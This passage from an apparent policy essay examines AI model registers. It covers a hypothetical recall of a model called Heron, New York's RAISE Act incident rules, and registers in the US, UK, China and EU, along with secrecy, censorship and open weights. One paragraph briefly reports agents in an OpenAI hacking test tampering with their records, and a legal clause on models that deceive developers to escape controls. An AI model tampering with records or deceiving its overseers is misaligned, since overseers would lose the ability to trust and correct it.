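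Under a stronger law, the agency could recall Heron by sending an order to the urgent contact and changing the model's status to "suspended". The developer would switch the model off on its own machines within minutes. Hospitals and software companies that are legally allowed to use only registered models would see the new status and stop using it too. The entry also lists two related models, so the agency would have the developer test those for the same fault. After a repair and a new review, the agency would change the status back.

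Parts of this work only if the entry is up to date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, so the named engineer could have left the company five months before the call. Developers should probably have a much shorter deadline for updating urgent contacts than for the rest of the entry.

The public would learn little from the incident report in New York, because it is exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2028, the office will send the governor and leading legislators a yearly summary with anonymised, combined figures. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the injured patients could not sue under the RAISE Act, though they might still be able to sue under other laws.

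New York's definition of a critical safety incident could also leave out the most serious one so far, the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the company might have had to report that the agents tampered with their records, but its lawyers could have disputed this past the 72-hour reporting deadline.

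### Missing and thin entries

Registers of AI have had mixed results. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No existing model met that threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote about the rule in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

Britain has a register of the algorithms its public bodies use. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no central government department had added a system in the nine months since ministers said entries would be compulsory. Several departments published entries within weeks of the story.

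New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. The law doesn't create a register, but it has the same weakness as the EU's exemption, because each employer judges whether its tool is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had no such tool. A register would largely solve that problem if companies had to record any claim that they are exempt.

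China's register of generative services has many entries because companies must register before they can launch. This suggests that tying registration to market access matters more than the size of the fine. British departments had nothing to gain from registering and could delay without consequence. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal resembles China's register in this one respect, since a developer would need an entry to find customers.

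A register with an outdated threshold would have gaps even if every developer complied, since most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below 10^26 operations. Anthropic would still have to register in New York if it had trained one larger model, but it would not have to report incidents involving the smaller ones. The state could fix part of this without a new law, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* allows the oversight office to consider further reporting requirements. The legislature would have to change the definition of a frontier model.

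### Burdens and secrets

The time that registration takes is a weak objection to registers of frontier developers. Start-ups have fewer people to do the work, but a company that earns more than $500 million a year has enough staff. New York also bills these companies for the cost of running the scheme. McKernon and colleagues would reduce the work further by letting a developer keep detailed entries only for the most capable models in each family.

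The burden is more real in the EU, where a firm with five employees may have to register a tool that sorts job applications. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of* reports lighter registration and documentation duties for firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. Lighter duties seem better than a full exemption, because a small firm's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large firm's.

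Trade secrets are a harder problem. Details of training methods could help rivals catch up, and a spy could learn from a complete register which data centres to attack and how a company guards its weights. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want the entries kept confidential. But outsiders couldn't use a confidential register to check a company's claims, and would have to trust officials to notice false ones.

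Making some fields public and keeping others confidential, as in Heron's entry, preserves most of both benefits. New York has a useful rule for the documents that developers publish under the same law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lets a company black out trade secrets and security details, but the company must describe what it removed, justify the removal, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator or court can later check whether the justification was honest.

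### State control of speech

China's register is the best evidence for people who fear that registers will become tools of censorship. According to McKernon and colleagues, its main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and to prevent social disruption. To register a chatbot, a company has to test it against at least 2,000 questions, and the first category of forbidden answers in the official standard is content that violates "core socialist values".

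A register threatens free speech if officials can refuse or cancel an entry because of a model's output. McKernon and colleagues say their register would involve no licences and is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they list licences, limits on access, compulsory off switches and pauses among the measures it could later support. Critics are right to point this out, though anyone who wants a pause will see supporting such measures as the purpose of a register.

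Hadfield and colleagues' proposal carries more of this risk than New York's list. If customers may use only registered models, whoever can remove a model from the register can take it off the market. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic is a warning of how a government might use that power. A legislature could make registration automatic once a developer has filed all the required facts, and allow only a court to cancel it. That would leave no room for tests of political content such as China's.

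### Copies that nobody registers

Open weights limit what any register can do. An entry can record who published a model and when, but not where thousands of copies went or what people did to them. If Heron's weights were public, careful hospitals would heed its "suspended" status, but everyone else would ignore it.

A register also needs a rule for when an altered copy counts as a new model. Requiring an entry for every alteration would make a clinic register an open model it had adapted to its own forms, while requiring none would let someone strip out the safeguards and still say truthfully that the model came from a registered one. New York's rule is closer to the second option, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A person who retrains another company's model with little compute is therefore not a frontier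 developer.

A register could still be of some use. If developers had to register weights before publishing them, officials would have a last chance to ask for tests. Companies that rent out computers could check whether the large models their customers run are registered, which would cover many businesses that don't own enough chips to run them themselves. It would not cover a criminal with a few machines at home, or a server in a country that keeps no register.
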